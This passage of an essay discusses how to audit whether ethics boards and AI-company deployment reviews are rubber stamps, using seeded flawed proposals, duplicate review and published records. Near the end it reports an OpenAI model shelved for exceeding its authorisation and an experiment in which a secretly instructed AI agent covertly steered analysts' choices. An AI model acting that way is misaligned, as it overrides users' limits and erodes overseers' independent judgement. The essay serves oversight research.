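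Company board minutes give a better idea of what can be learned from such records. In *What do Boards Really Do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. They had the minutes of 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, according to NBER's summary of the same title. The directors disagreed with the chief executive only 3.3% of the time, and in 99% of the matters they discussed, they had only one option before them.

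Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach concluded that the directors were active monitors, even though that record looks like rubber-stamping. Directors asked for more information or an update on 8% of the matters and took some initiative of their own on 8.1%. In 63% of meetings, they did at least one of these things or did not vote with the chief executive.

The 63% figure is less impressive than it looks because each meeting deals with several matters. If directors have a 15% chance of stepping in on each of six matters, they will step in at least once in 62% of meetings while leaving 85% of matters alone. Counting interventions per decision is therefore more useful than counting them per meeting. Neither count shows whether directors stepped in on the matters that needed it, and a request for an update may have no effect.

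Still, most of what these directors did to question management would not appear in a tally of approvals and refusals.

#### Interviewing members and applicants

Researchers studying ethics review have mostly interviewed board members. Of the 31 interview-based papers that Nicholls and colleagues found, 24 included board members, eight included researchers and only four included people who had taken part in a study. Board members have an obvious reason to think well of their own work, and nearly all of those Gray and colleagues interviewed in the 1970s did.

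General questions such as "Do you review carefully?" are of little use. An interviewer could instead pick a proposal that the board approved last week and ask each member separately to name its greatest risk and explain what the board did about it. People forget details, so one member's failure to answer proves little. But if none of eight members can name a risk in a dangerous trial, they probably did not discuss it properly.

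Applicants can provide information that the minutes omit. They know what they changed before submitting, which questions they had trouble answering, and whether they have learned to expect the same comments every time. Some will be angry about a refusal, so the interviewer should also talk to applicants whose proposals were approved easily. These applicants have less to complain about and may be more candid about how little the board asked.

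### Signs that a board is paying attention

The following signs help show whether members are engaging with a proposal. Even a good board won't show all of them in every case, and a careless board can fake some.

| Sign | Innocent reason for its absence | How easily a board can stage it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons that fit only this proposal | The proposal is routine | Easily, by copying details from the application |
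| Questions that change the proposal | The applicant had already fixed the problems | With some effort, since the applicant has to change something |
| Outside help with unfamiliar subjects | The members already know the subject | Fairly easily, by choosing an adviser who will agree |
| Recorded dissent | Members settled the disagreement before voting | Very easily, with a "no" vote that changes nothing |
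| Refusals that survive appeal | Applicants revise their proposals instead of appealing | With difficulty, if the appeal panel is independent |

A sign of careful review that is easy to fake is weak evidence, even if most good boards show it. Suppose 80% of careful boards give specific reasons, but so do 60% of careless ones. If you initially thought there was a 50% chance that a board was careful, seeing specific reasons would raise that to only 57%. If only 10% of careless boards gave such reasons, it would rise to 89%.

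A simple way to check whether a board's reasons are specific to each proposal is to remove the titles from its letters and ask an outsider to match each letter to one of five similar proposals. Guessing would succeed a fifth of the time. A higher success rate shows only that the letters contain details from the right proposals, which a clerk could have copied. A reason is stronger evidence of deliberation when it connects two distant parts of the file, such as a drug's side effect on page 12 and the decision on page 40 to admit patients with weak hearts.

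**Questions that change the proposal.** Thomas Harter, who chairs a hospital ethics board in the United States, told Kusterbeck about a surgeon's team that wanted to test whether a pain drug reduced shoulder pain after an operation. The board's scientific reviewers knew of earlier studies in which the drug had made no significant difference, and asked why patients should take part in another one. The lead researcher asked for a chance to explain how the new trial was different, and the board delayed its vote.

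A reviewer's question is hard to fake if asking it requires knowing the literature. But delaying approval over that question doesn't guarantee a better study, because the researcher might only write a more persuasive introduction. Auditors need to compare the original and revised proposals. They should also be wary if applicants keep making the same obvious mistake, because some people leave an easy error in the hope that reviewers will find it and not look for others.

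Another board in Kusterbeck's article reviewed a plan to put cameras on babies' cribs to study sudden infant death. Members wondered whether courts could use the recordings in child-abuse cases and whether visitors such as nannies would have to consent. They deferred the study until legal and privacy experts could advise them. Admitting that they lacked the knowledge was a good sign. Auditors can check whether the board ever acts on advice it didn't want, since a board that consults only friendly experts will seldom get such advice.

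**Dissent.** Sara Huston, a geneticist who has served on an ethics board, told Kusterbeck about a study that was heading for approval. She thought its real purpose was to earn money for the institution, and objected just before the motion to approve. The board ended up opposing the study. If every other member came to agree with her, the final vote would show no dissent, and auditors who looked only for split votes would miss that one member had changed the result.

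A board that wants to look independent could let its members take turns voting against proposals that are certain to pass, so dissent is more meaningful when the member gives a reason and the others answer it. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* warns that a few people often dominate discussions because of their authority, expertise or personality, and suggests regularly asking members whether they feel heard. Members need to be able to answer anonymously, because those who are afraid to object in meetings will be just as afraid to say so under their own names.

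**Refusals that survive appeal** are the hardest sign to fake, but only if the people hearing the appeal can overturn the decision and have no stake in it. Officials at an American university cannot overrule its ethics board's refusals, so the fact that a refusal stands there is not evidence of good judgement.

Appeals are also a biased sample, because applicants with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Even if a panel overturns half of the appeals, the board may have been right about most of its refusals. An auditor can get a fairer result by sending the panel a random sample of all refused proposals, mixed with approved ones, with the original decisions removed.

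## What technology companies disclose about their deployment reviews

Auditing approved files requires access to them, which outsiders seldom get at a technology company. They usually have to rely on what the company publishes, what its executives tell reporters and how its products behave after release.

### Microsoft counts its reviews but not their results

Microsoft reviews its AI products in two ways before release. Product teams submit new generative AI products and features to in-house experts, who check how the teams have handled the risks. Employees must also report a project to a programme called Sensitive Uses if its foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect people's legal status or opportunities in life, injure them or restrict their human rights.

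According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), the programme has received over 1,900 submissions since 2019, more than 450 of them between July 2025 and June 2026. In the same twelve months, teams submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI cases. Adding the two counts may count some cases twice.

Both numbers have grown. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* counts more than 1,300 generative AI cases for 2024, so the volume has almost doubled. Its chapter on release decisions gives no total for Sensitive Uses, but the other editions allow a rough estimate. In the first edition, published in May 2024, Microsoft counted over 900 submissions since 2019, including 300 in 2023. That leaves about 550 between that count and July 2025.

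The release chapters of the 2025 and 2026 editions do not report how many projects reviewers approved unchanged, altered or refused. An outsider therefore can't calculate an approval rate or an upper limit on the detection rate.

Microsoft's disclosures would be much more useful if they included the number of sensitive projects that its reviewers refused or substantively changed. Suppose that number were 45 out of 450, and outside readers judged 20% of a random sample of first submissions to be seriously flawed. About 90 of the 450 would then be flawed, so the reviewers could have caught at most half of them. The outside readers would still have to estimate the 20%, because the programme selects projects for their high stakes, whether or not they are flawed. Even a well-designed tool that helps hospitals decide whom to treat first would be included.

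The counts may also leave out projects that teams abandoned. Microsoft describes its count of nearly 2,500 as cases submitted for guidance in one place, features or products in another, and releases in a third. If the number covers only releases, it excludes projects that reviewers stopped.

Microsoft breaks down the 450 sensitive projects by subject. More than 30% involved AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, or similar technology. Nearly 30% were products built for particular customers, and nearly 21% of those were in healthcare and life sciences. That is roughly 28 custom health projects, but the breakdown doesn't show whether reviewers changed any of them.

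Microsoft publishes a breakdown of how it classifies problems that people report in its products, so commercial secrecy doesn't fully explain the lack of one for release reviews. In 2025 its security response centre received over 11,000 submissions and escalated more than 600 to full AI safety or security cases. Staff classified 28% of the cases as not vulnerabilities, 13% as involving harm from AI and 7.4% as not safety harms, and they could not reproduce another 4.5%. A similar breakdown for release reviews could show the shares approved unchanged, changed, withdrawn and refused without identifying any product. Employees have to report sensitive projects, which should ease any worry at Microsoft that teams would avoid a programme known for refusals.

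Reports of problems could also help establish how often reviewers miss flaws. For example, outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to open files without leaving the usual trace in a customer's audit log. Microsoft searched over 90 million security logs, found no evidence of harm to customers, and fixed the fault. To count this as a missed flaw, an auditor would need to know which review should have caught it. The workplace version of Copilot had gone through privacy and security reviews and a review by responsible-AI experts, and a logging fault looks more like the security reviewers' responsibility.

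### Sorting projects by questionnaire

Nearly 2,500 cases a year is about ten every working day. The release chapter doesn't give the number of reviewers or the time they spend on a case, so the reading-time test that exposed quick approvals in Utah isn't possible here.

Projects don't all get the same scrutiny. An employee answers a few factual questions about the project, and software then selects the requirements that apply to it. This leaves experts more time for difficult projects, but it depends on accurate answers. A psychiatrist who described the wristband in her study at length and barely mentioned the medication could mislead a questionnaire as easily as she could a hurried clerk.

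Microsoft has added quality checks to this process, and the results might already amount to a small audit. Suppose the checkers re-examined a random sample of 200 projects that received the lightest requirements and found that 6 belonged in a stricter group. The error rate would be 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 6%. Publishing the result would let readers see how well the sorting works, but not how well the experts judge the projects that reach them.

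Microsoft also bans some uses in advance. It added restrictions to match the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits practices such as social scoring (rating people by their behaviour). A ban like this can reduce refusals even if reviewers apply the same standards, because teams stop submitting projects that have no chance of approval. Anyone comparing refusals from year to year would need to know when each ban began.

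Meta has moved to automate its product risk reviews. The reading-time test does not work for an automated reviewer, because software can process a file in seconds whether its judgement is good or bad. A better check would have people judge a random sample of past products without seeing the software's verdicts. The sample should include products that the software passed without referring them to a person, because otherwise the check would miss risks that the software failed to recognise. An outsider would need Meta's files to do this.

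### Conditions on products that passed

Microsoft describes some of its reviews in enough detail to allow a limited version of the test that counts substantive conditions. The clearest example is Smart Impression, which drafts the summary of a radiologist's report. The main danger was that a draft might not match what the radiologist had found. Microsoft reports that the Sensitive Uses reviewers issued requirements and that the product team added several safeguards to meet them. The feature stays off until a radiologist asks for a draft, and the radiologist must approve the draft before it can enter a patient's record.

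Those changes are clearly substantive, since they affect how the product protects patients. In other cases it is hard to tell whether the reviewers were responsible for a change. Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that can send emails and arrange meetings, must ask the user before it sends or alters anything, unless the original instructions gave permission. Microsoft reports that the Sensitive Uses team helped identify the risks and that the product team added this safeguard, but the product team may have planned it all along. To find out, someone would have to compare the first version submitted with the version released, as with the ethics committees.

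Microsoft also chose which cases to describe, and Smart Impression, Cowork and the health assistant Copilot Health all reached users. Microsoft released Copilot Health first to selected American adults, after more than 250 clinicians had helped evaluate it. Careful review of a product that deserved release is a good sign, but it doesn't show whether the same reviewers would reject one that should never be released.

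Smart Impression's main safeguard is radiologists' review of its drafts, which, like an ethics board's review, could become a rubber stamp. By the end of a public trial, radiologists were accepting half the drafts unchanged and almost three-quarters with no more than minor edits. The drafts may have been good, or some radiologists may have signed them without checking closely. Microsoft had practising radiologists help to evaluate the drafts for errors before each release. The safeguard is probably working if users mainly edited drafts with the kinds of error those evaluations found, but it is a rubber stamp if they accepted faulty drafts as readily as sound ones.

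A safeguard that works in a test can also be missing in use. In Microsoft's tests, its Phi-4 speech model guessed sensitive facts about speakers, such as their personality or country of origin, in response to 27% of prompts. Instructing the model not to do this cut the rate to 0.4%. But the company released Phi models openly, so a developer who downloads one could leave the instruction out. An auditor would want to know whether the reviewers had considered this.

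Outsiders can do part of a fresh audit without the company's files by testing a product once it is on sale. Microsoft asked NewsGuard, whose journalists rate news sources, to test whether Microsoft's image generator, Designer, would illustrate well-known false stories. Of the 275 images, 12% contained problematic content. Microsoft improved the safeguards, reran the prompts that had caused trouble and found problems in 3.6% of the new images. The improvement might be smaller with new prompts, because Microsoft had already seen these.

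The first result shows that the product's safeguards let some misleading images through, but not whether the reviewers had overlooked the problem or had known about it and accepted it. NewsGuard was trying to produce such images, so ordinary users would presumably see far fewer.

### Refusals that executives chose to describe

Most publicly known refusals have come from executives. In April 2019, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had turned down a California police force that wanted to use facial recognition on everyone its officers pulled over (Claims Journal, 2019). He also said it had refused to install facial recognition in the capital of a country that the campaign group Freedom House classes as not free (Weiss, 2019).

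In 2021, the AI ethics chiefs at Google, Microsoft and IBM told Reuters about previously unreported decisions made by panels of executives or other leaders. Claims Journal's *Money, Mimicry and Mind Control* (2021) includes one of these, IBM's rejection of a client's request for an advanced facial-recognition system. Andrew Moore of Google Cloud gave Fortune (2022) another example from Lemonaid, a review process for AI systems custom-built for customers.

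| Company | What it turned down | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Face scans by police in California | More mistakes about women and minorities |
| Microsoft | Facial recognition in a capital city | Risk to freedom of assembly |
| Google Cloud | AI to help a financial firm choose borrowers | Bias by race and gender |
| Google Cloud | Software to judge how stressed callers are from their breathing and voice | Racial or ethnic bias |
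| Google | New features that analyse emotions | Cultural insensitivity |

These cases show that the companies have sometimes given up a possible sale or feature on ethical grounds, but they can't be used to calculate a refusal rate. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* mentions the California request as one of several that Microsoft judged out of line with its principles, so the company has declined other projects too. Executives also have more reason to describe refusals that make the company look principled than to mention times when managers overruled the reviewers.

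Several of the examples involve race or policing, subjects on which a company could expect public criticism. A company's panel might be reacting to the controversy more than to the risk, like the ethics boards that seemed more likely to block politically sensitive research. Distinguishing the two would require cases in which an uncontroversial product was dangerous or a controversial one was safe.

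Microsoft's facial-recognition decisions come closest to such a comparison. Weiss reports that the company refused to sell the technology to the police and the foreign capital but sold it to an American prison, a more self-contained setting. A panel that only wanted to avoid controversy might have refused the prison too, so the decisions are some evidence, though weak with only three cases, that Microsoft considered how customers would use the product. A mistaken match can harm prisoners too, and outsiders can't see how Microsoft weighed that risk.

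The stated reason for the California refusal has also varied. In 2019 Smith stressed that the system had learned mostly from pictures of white men, which would lead police to question innocent women and minorities disproportionately. Biometric Update later reported that Microsoft called the use "premature" and wanted public debate and new laws first. Both reasons may have mattered from the start, but they lead to different decisions later, because better training data might overcome the objection about accuracy but not the lack of laws. The reviewers' original written decision would show which objection they had considered decisive.

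In June 2020 Microsoft replaced case-by-case decisions about selling facial recognition to American police departments with a general rule. Smith announced that the company would not sell them the technology until the country had a national law governing it (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition*). Like the company's other bans, this one could by itself reduce the number of refusals.

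IBM and Amazon had barred police from using their technology shortly before, Amazon only a day earlier. Each company could see what the others had done, and all of them faced the same public pressure, so their decisions should not be treated as a duplicate review in which three panels agreed.

*Voice mimicry and mind control* (Euronews, 2021) reports that Google discussed its decision on lending internally for weeks. That suggests the panel took the project seriously. To judge how carefully Google reviews projects in general, an outsider would also need to know how long it spent on the ones it approved, since refusals can take longer than approvals, as they did for the Utah judges.

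### Other boards with a public record

NSO Group has published the share of potential sales that it refused over human rights concerns. Its best-known product, Pegasus, lets a government secretly take control of someone's phone, and investigators have found it on the phones of journalists and human rights activists. A high refusal rate alone would prove little, but the evidence of misuse could help identify customers that NSO approved and should have recognised as dangerous. Comparing the number of those customers with the number it refused would give an upper limit on the share of recognisably dangerous customers that its reviews caught.

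Outsiders can only begin that calculation from the published record. Investigators can sometimes work out which government was probably responsible for an attack, but they don't have a full list of the company's customers or of the buyers it turned away. A government might also have had a good record when it bought Pegasus and begun spying on journalists later.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an ethics board of outside experts who could advise the company but not stop it. In 2022 Axon announced plans for drones armed with Tasers, although a majority of the board had recently advised against even a limited trial. Most of the members resigned. Their reasoned objections to a particular proposal, and their resignations over it, are strong evidence that those members were not rubber-stamping. But the case also shows that a board's good judgement may not protect anyone if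 the company can ignore it.

In that case the public learned both what the board had advised and what the company did next, so outsiders could check whether the company followed the advice. Microsoft's case studies lack this information. A fair count of how often Axon followed its board's advice would include every recommendation, because a single public dispute can't show the overall pattern and members would have had less reason to publicise the occasions when the company quietly accepted their advice.

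The police force in the West Midlands of England has a data ethics committee that advises it on projects that use data about people, such as software for predicting crime. The committee's minutes are public, so readers could use them to run several of the earlier tests. They could follow a project from one meeting to the next, separate substantive conditions from requests for information, and check whether the committee's reasons fit that project or could apply to any project. They could also check whether members asked more of projects that outside raters considered risky.

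The committee's advice is not binding, so anyone using the minutes to judge whether review protects the public would need to find out what the police did afterwards, especially when the committee had objected.

At Stanford University, a panel reviews AI research for possible harm to society. American ethics boards mostly consider risks to a study's participants, so they might approve a project that could later help a government track dissidents if its participants faced no danger. Researchers applying for certain grants had to explain the risks to society, and how they would address them, before receiving the money (Bernstein et al., 2021). The panel asked some of them to revise their plans.

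An auditor can use this kind of record to count the changes made before final approval. But the panel reviews a written statement about risks, and a researcher can improve the statement without changing the research. An auditor could compare the statement with what the researchers had done a year later. For example, if they had promised to withhold a dangerous dataset, the auditor could check whether they had published it.

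### Who can stop a new AI model

At OpenAI, executives can overrule the company's reviewers. At Microsoft, the president, Brad Smith, and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead the council that oversees responsible AI. The other members are vice presidents from engineering, sales and other parts of the business. They know the products well and have the authority to delay them, but some also run the divisions that would lose money from a delay.

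Microsoft's first edition describes senior experts examining a product team's safeguards before launch. When they find gaps, they agree on next steps with the team and its leaders. Reviewers who need the agreement of the people they review may find it hard to insist on an unpopular change. An auditor should therefore ask who decided when the two sides could not agree, and how often the product launched in those cases.

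Microsoft has made a firmer promise about its most capable models. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the company promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently reduce, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. The strength of this promise depends largely on who decides whether a risk has been sufficiently reduced. Outsiders could check whether Microsoft had kept its promise if it published each model's test results and the threshold that would have triggered a pause.

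Some AI models already get something close to a duplicate review. OpenAI decides whether to release a model, and Microsoft then does its own review before offering it to customers. Microsoft reviewed every flagship model it added to its Azure OpenAI Service in 2024, according to the 2025 edition of its report. Outsiders could compare the two companies' lists to find models that OpenAI released but Microsoft offered much later or not at all.

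A model's absence would only suggest that Microsoft's reviewers had rejected it, because Microsoft might have left it out for commercial reasons. The reviews are also far from independent, since Microsoft knows that OpenAI has approved the model and both companies earn money when customers use it. If Microsoft approved every model, its reviewers might have independently agreed with OpenAI's or simply relied on them. Any conditions Microsoft added would be more informative than its approvals, especially if they addressed a danger OpenAI had missed.

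#### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

The decision is good evidence that OpenAI does not release every model it plans to. The refusal is also very unlikely to have been random, because the reported reason concerns a specific fault that would matter to users. Someone who asks an AI agent to tidy one folder needs to know that it won't delete files in another.

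We can learn much less from Astra about how reliably OpenAI catches such faults. If we treat it as one seriously flawed proposal that OpenAI caught, the formula for seeded proposals gives a 95% lower limit of only 5% on the company's detection rate. Even that is generous, because the formula assumes that someone chose the test case beforehand. People are discussing Astra because OpenAI held it back, and they would have paid less attention to a flawed model that passed unnoticed.

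Outsiders also can't tell from the decision who stopped the model. The Safety Advisory Group may have recommended against release and the executives agreed, or the executives may have acted first because they feared bad publicity. Patients and customers are equally safe either way, but only the first would be evidence that the reviewers have influence. The shelving may also be temporary. If OpenAI repairs the fault and releases the model later, the case should be counted as a repair, and outsiders should check whether the new version does better on the same tests.

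The most useful comparison would be with the models that OpenAI did release. Suppose the company published how often each of its last ten models, including Astra, exceeded its authority in the same internal test. If Astra did so far more often than the other nine, the decision not to release it would look like a response to risk. If three released models did just as badly, something other than the test result must explain the decision.

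## Run the tests inside a technology company

A technology company checking its own deployment reviews has the files, access to the reviewers and the authority to send them a flawed proposal, all of which outsiders lack. It can use most of the tests that researchers have tried on ethics committees and judges. But product review differs from their work in several ways, so some of the tests would give misleading results unless the company adapted them.

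### How product review differs

A software company's deployment board might review an assistant that tells hospital staff which emergency patients to see first. The reviewers have probably known about the assistant for months, because they also advise product teams. One of them may approve the final application in two minutes because she read the design in March. A short review time is therefore weak evidence of rubber-stamping unless the company also logs the earlier meetings. Counting the conditions the board attaches to its approvals can mislead too, because the team may have made its most important changes before it applied.

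The company can track what reviewers change by saving a dated copy of each plan when the team first talks to them. Auditors can then compare that copy with the released product and ask who suggested each change. Duplicate review also works well with little adaptation. A second panel that never advised the team may notice a weakness that the first reviewers missed because they helped design the plan.

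Products also keep changing after approval. The team might update the assistant every week, or replace the AI model underneath it with a newer one that makes different mistakes. An audit of the approved file would then describe a version that nobody uses any more. Auditors should pick approved products at random six months later and check whether they still have the safeguards the board required. If 9 out of 30 have lost one, the number of conditions the board imposed overstates how well it protects customers. Testers can also submit a routine-looking update that removes a safeguard and see whether anyone sends it back to the reviewers.

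Since executives can overrule the reviewers, the company needs to measure both the reviewers' detection rate and its own. Suppose the reviewers object to 8 of 10 seriously flawed products and the executives launch 3 of those 8 anyway. The reviewers' detection rate is 80%, but the company's is only 50%, which is the rate that matters to patients. Some objections deserve to be overruled, so outside readers should judge the disputed products without knowing which side won. To test the executives with a seeded proposal, the testers would have to let the reviewers' objection reach them, with perhaps one member of the board of directors knowing that the proposal is fake.

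The same separation would be useful for AI systems that a company uses only internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI companies set up an oversight board and a dedicated team to supervise such uses. If a dangerous system were approved, an auditor would need to know whether the team had missed the danger or the board had ignored the team's warning.

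Major releases are too rare for statistical tests. If a company planned four seriously flawed models in a year and its reviewers stopped all four, the 95% lower limit on their detection rate would be only 47%. The company can run these tests on the hundreds of smaller decisions about features, customers and updates, but reviewers who handle those well might still yield to pressure over a flagship model, so someone from outside needs to read the whole argument for each major release.

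METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, has done this for Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Anthropic had published a report on the risks of its models, including the risk from automating AI research. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers wrote that they did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. They thought a survey Anthropic used was weak evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. An outsider can make this kind of criticism after reading a single case, and Anthropic's staff can answer it point by point.

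Finally, people who want to ship the product may control the reviewers' pay and promotion. Records could show whether reviewers impose fewer conditions as a launch date approaches, but teams may also have fixed more problems by then. A clearer test would be to add a sentence to a random half of the seeded proposals saying that a vice president has already announced the launch. If reviewers catch fewer flaws in that half, the pressure is probably affecting their judgement.

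### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a company's board receives 400 products in a year. It refuses 6, attaches substantive conditions to 90 and approves 284 with minor changes or none. Teams withdraw the other 20. The company could truthfully announce that its board approved 98% of the products it decided on, or that 29% of submissions were refused, given substantive conditions or withdrawn. The second figure makes the same board sound tougher.

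#### The records

The auditors first ask the teams behind the 20 withdrawals why they withdrew, because a withdrawal counts as board action only if the reviewers' objections caused it. Eight withdrew because of the objections and seven for commercial reasons, and nobody can remember why the other five did. The board therefore acted on between 104 and 109 products, or 26% to 27%.

Next, the auditors check whether the board attaches conditions more often to riskier products. They measure risk by a category that the company set before review, which avoids paying outsiders to rate 400 products. A hundred of the products are for health, hiring, lending or policing, and 300 are for less sensitive uses. The board attached substantive conditions to 45 products in each group, which is 45% of the sensitive ones and 15% of the rest. The odds ratio is 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.8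 to 7.7, so the board appears to take risk into account.

The auditors then read the letters. In 33 of the 45 letters about sensitive products, the only substantive condition was the same standard paragraph requiring a person to approve every output. The same was true of 9 letters about the other products. Excluding those letters, the board attached a condition written for the particular product to 12 of the 100 sensitive products and 36 of the 300 others, which is 12% of each group.

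The standard paragraph may be an excellent rule for hospital software, but a clerk could add it after reading only the product's category. The difference between the groups is therefore no longer good evidence that anyone studied the products. Because the records don't settle the main question, the auditors decide to pay for a duplicate review.

#### Forty products, reviewed twice

The auditors randomly select 20 of the 96 products that the board refused or attached substantive conditions to, and 20 of the 284 it approved with minor changes or none. A panel from another part of the company, whose members have never worked with these teams, reviews the original submission for each product. The panel refuses or attaches substantive conditions to 13 of the 20 products in the first group and 4 of the 20 in the second.

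If the second panel's decisions were unrelated to the board's, a split this uneven would happen only about 1% of the time, so the two panels are responding to some of the same things. They identified the same problem with the product in 8 of the 13 cases. In the other 5, they shared only the standard paragraph, which both panels know from company policy.

The four products that only the second panel faulted need attention at once, because customers are already using them. If the same proportion holds for all 284 products, the panel would have objected to about 57 that the board let through. Because the sample had only 20 products, the number could be from about 16 to 124. Some of those objections would be mistaken, and the comparison can't show which.

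#### Twenty-four planted proposals

To get cases with a known answer, the auditors take realistic plans from 24 product teams and write a sound version and a seriously flawed version of each. In the flawed version of the hospital assistant, for example, the team has tested the software's accuracy only on adults, although the hospital will also use it for children. The auditors draw lots to choose 12 plans to submit in the flawed version, and submit the rest in the sound version.

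Company reviewers can open the product and try it, which an ethics committee usually can't do. Each plan therefore needs a working demonstration that matches its description, or the reviewers may notice that the product doesn't exist. Team leaders submit the plans under their own names, and a director with no stake in any launch keeps the sealed list. The 24 cases, spread over a year, add 6% to the board's workload.

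| Version submitted | Board flags it | Board does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously flawed (12) | 7 | 5 |
| Sound (12) | 2 | 10 |

If only objections to the planted flaw count, the detection rate is 58% (95% confidence interval about 28% to 85%). The false-alarm rate is 17% (95% confidence interval about 2% to 48%). Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.09.

The clearest finding is that the board is not highly reliable on flaws like these. A board that catches 90% of them would miss five or more out of 12 in only about one of every 230 tests. The company should stop telling customers that its reviewers catch nearly every serious problem, if it has been doing so.

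Whether the board is a rubber stamp is less certain. It flagged flawed proposals more often than sound ones, but the difference could be luck because there were so few cases. The duplicate review is also evidence against rubber-stamping, although two panels from the same company may share the same prejudices. The auditors can report that the board probably distinguishes some flawed products from sound ones, though the planted cases alone don't establish this, and that it missed 5 of the 12 serious flaws they planted. These results don't justify concluding that the board passed or that its approvals are meaningless.

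On the same numbers, a one-sided version of Fisher's test, which counts only splits in the board's favour, gives a p-value of about 0.045. This is just below the usual threshold, so the company could announce a "statistically significant" success. The auditors must therefore choose the test before they see the results. They should also fix the number of cases in advance, because a company that keeps adding proposals until the p-value falls below the threshold will sometimes get a significant result by chance.

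A second round would help a great deal if the auditors had planned it from the start. If it gave the same result as the first, the board would have flagged 14 of 24 flawed proposals and 4 of 24 sound ones across both rounds. The p-value would fall to about 0.006, strong evidence that the board can tell flawed proposals from sound ones. The interval for the detection rate would narrow only to about 37% to 78%.

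The test can't reliably show how many bad products the company released. If the board flagged ordinary products at the same rates as the test cases, then acting on 26% of them implies that about 22% were seriously flawed and that the board approved about 37 of those. But the test can't exclude a false-alarm rate of 26%, and at that rate the board would have acted on just as many products even if none were flawed. A better way to estimate the number is to have outside readers examine a random sample of the approved products.

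### When an AI agent writes the proposal

AI agents already do much of the work of AI research, and staff at AI companies may soon be asked to approve an agent's plan to start an expensive training run or use a new model inside the company. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report Apollo Research published in November, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) suggest what companies should disclose about such approvals.

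They want each company to list the decisions that only people may authorise, such as large training runs, internal deployments and shutdowns. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions, but they note that it has not said which ones. They also want companies to describe any case in which an AI agent made one of the listed decisions anyway.

Their third suggestion is a seeded test. The company would mix deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents in with the real ones and report the share of the flawed ones that staff override. A low share could mean that staff are rubber-stamping the agents' proposals.

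The measure must also include sound proposals, as in tests of ethics boards. If people overrode 9 of 10 flawed proposals and 8 of 10 sound ones, the reported share of flawed proposals overridden would look excellent, but their judgement would have added little.

Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests plausibly overstate how well people detect flaws in real work, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one. If staff override only 3 of 10 flawed proposals when they may suspect a test, they probably do no better in routine work.

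Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes an experiment by three researchers at Anthropic that is relevant to how easily approval can become a formality. Fifty analysts used Claude Code, an AI agent, to decide whether an advice programme for farms was effective. They faced four choices of method, each between two reasonable options. The researchers had secretly told the agent to favour one option, picked at random, and to argue for it without distorting the data.

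The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if it had no influence. Those who had stated a preference before the agent gave its arguments switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in 6% when it agreed. Afterwards, 77% of the analysts used the agent's arguments in at least one answer, but only 15% said where the arguments had come from.

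This is good evidence that an agent can steer experts without their noticing, but weaker evidence that experts would approve a bad plan. Both options were reasonable, so an analyst who followed the agent made no mistake. The researchers had also told the agent to back down if the evidence went against its option. The experiment covered only one task, according to UA.News' *Analysts chose AI’s position in 86% of cases*.

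The agent had less influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the programme to all the farms, 54% of the analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured something else. If the two groups were about the same size, a gap like that among 50 people could easily be due to chance. The researchers explained that the recommendation depended more on the numerical results. Staff may be harder to steer when a company has set a clear threshold in advance, which would be a good reason to set thresholds for its reserved decisions.

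### Can an AI system be the second reviewer?

Duplicate review takes up a lot of experts' time. An AI system could give a second opinion on all 400 products in an afternoon, so companies will want to know whether its opinions are any good.

There is little direct evidence. Grohmann (2025), in *EthicAlly*, cites small trials from 2024 in which commercial AI models applied basic ethical standards to research proposals and flagged possible problems. He adds that hardly anyone has tested the concerns about using such models in ethics review. Companies have since replaced the models in those trials, so the results may understate what current ones can do. Grohmann's own system, EthicAlly, helps social scientists before they apply to a committee. It returns a report on a proposal within about a minute, with a risk score from 1 to 5 and suggested changes.

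Grohmann opposes replacing human committees and lists several dangers. A model may give slightly different answers if it reviews the same proposal twice, although human reviewers vary too. A model trained on a committee's past decisions could inherit its biases. Committee members may also think less carefully about a proposal if they believe the software has already done the hard part.

A second reviewer adds much less if it has inherited the board's biases. Suppose the board catches 58% of serious flaws and an AI reviewer catches 70%. If their mistakes are independent, together they catch about 87%. If the AI reviewer has learned from the board's own decisions and catches everything the board does plus a few more, together they catch only 70%. A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If the board wrongly flags 17% of sound products and the AI reviewer independently flags 20%, together they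 flag about a third.

The company can measure all this by giving the AI reviewer the same 24 planted proposals, several times each, and comparing the flaws it misses with those the board missed. The reviewer should not be the model that helped the product team write its plan, since a model that overlooked a danger while drafting may well overlook it again.

The Anthropic experiment is also relevant to the order of review. If reviewers read the AI system's verdict first, many will probably adopt it, and their decisions won't give the company an independent second opinion. Reviewers should therefore record their own decision and reasons before they see the verdict, and the company should keep that record even if they later change their decision.

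In the same experiment, 3 of the 50 analysts who used the agent made serious errors of method, as did 6 of the 11 who worked without it. The researchers warn against comparing the groups, because the 11 had chosen to work without the agent and had less experience on average. For now, an AI system seems most useful for picking out products that people should review again, since wrongly suspecting a sound product takes up only an hour of somebody's time.

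### Who should run the audit

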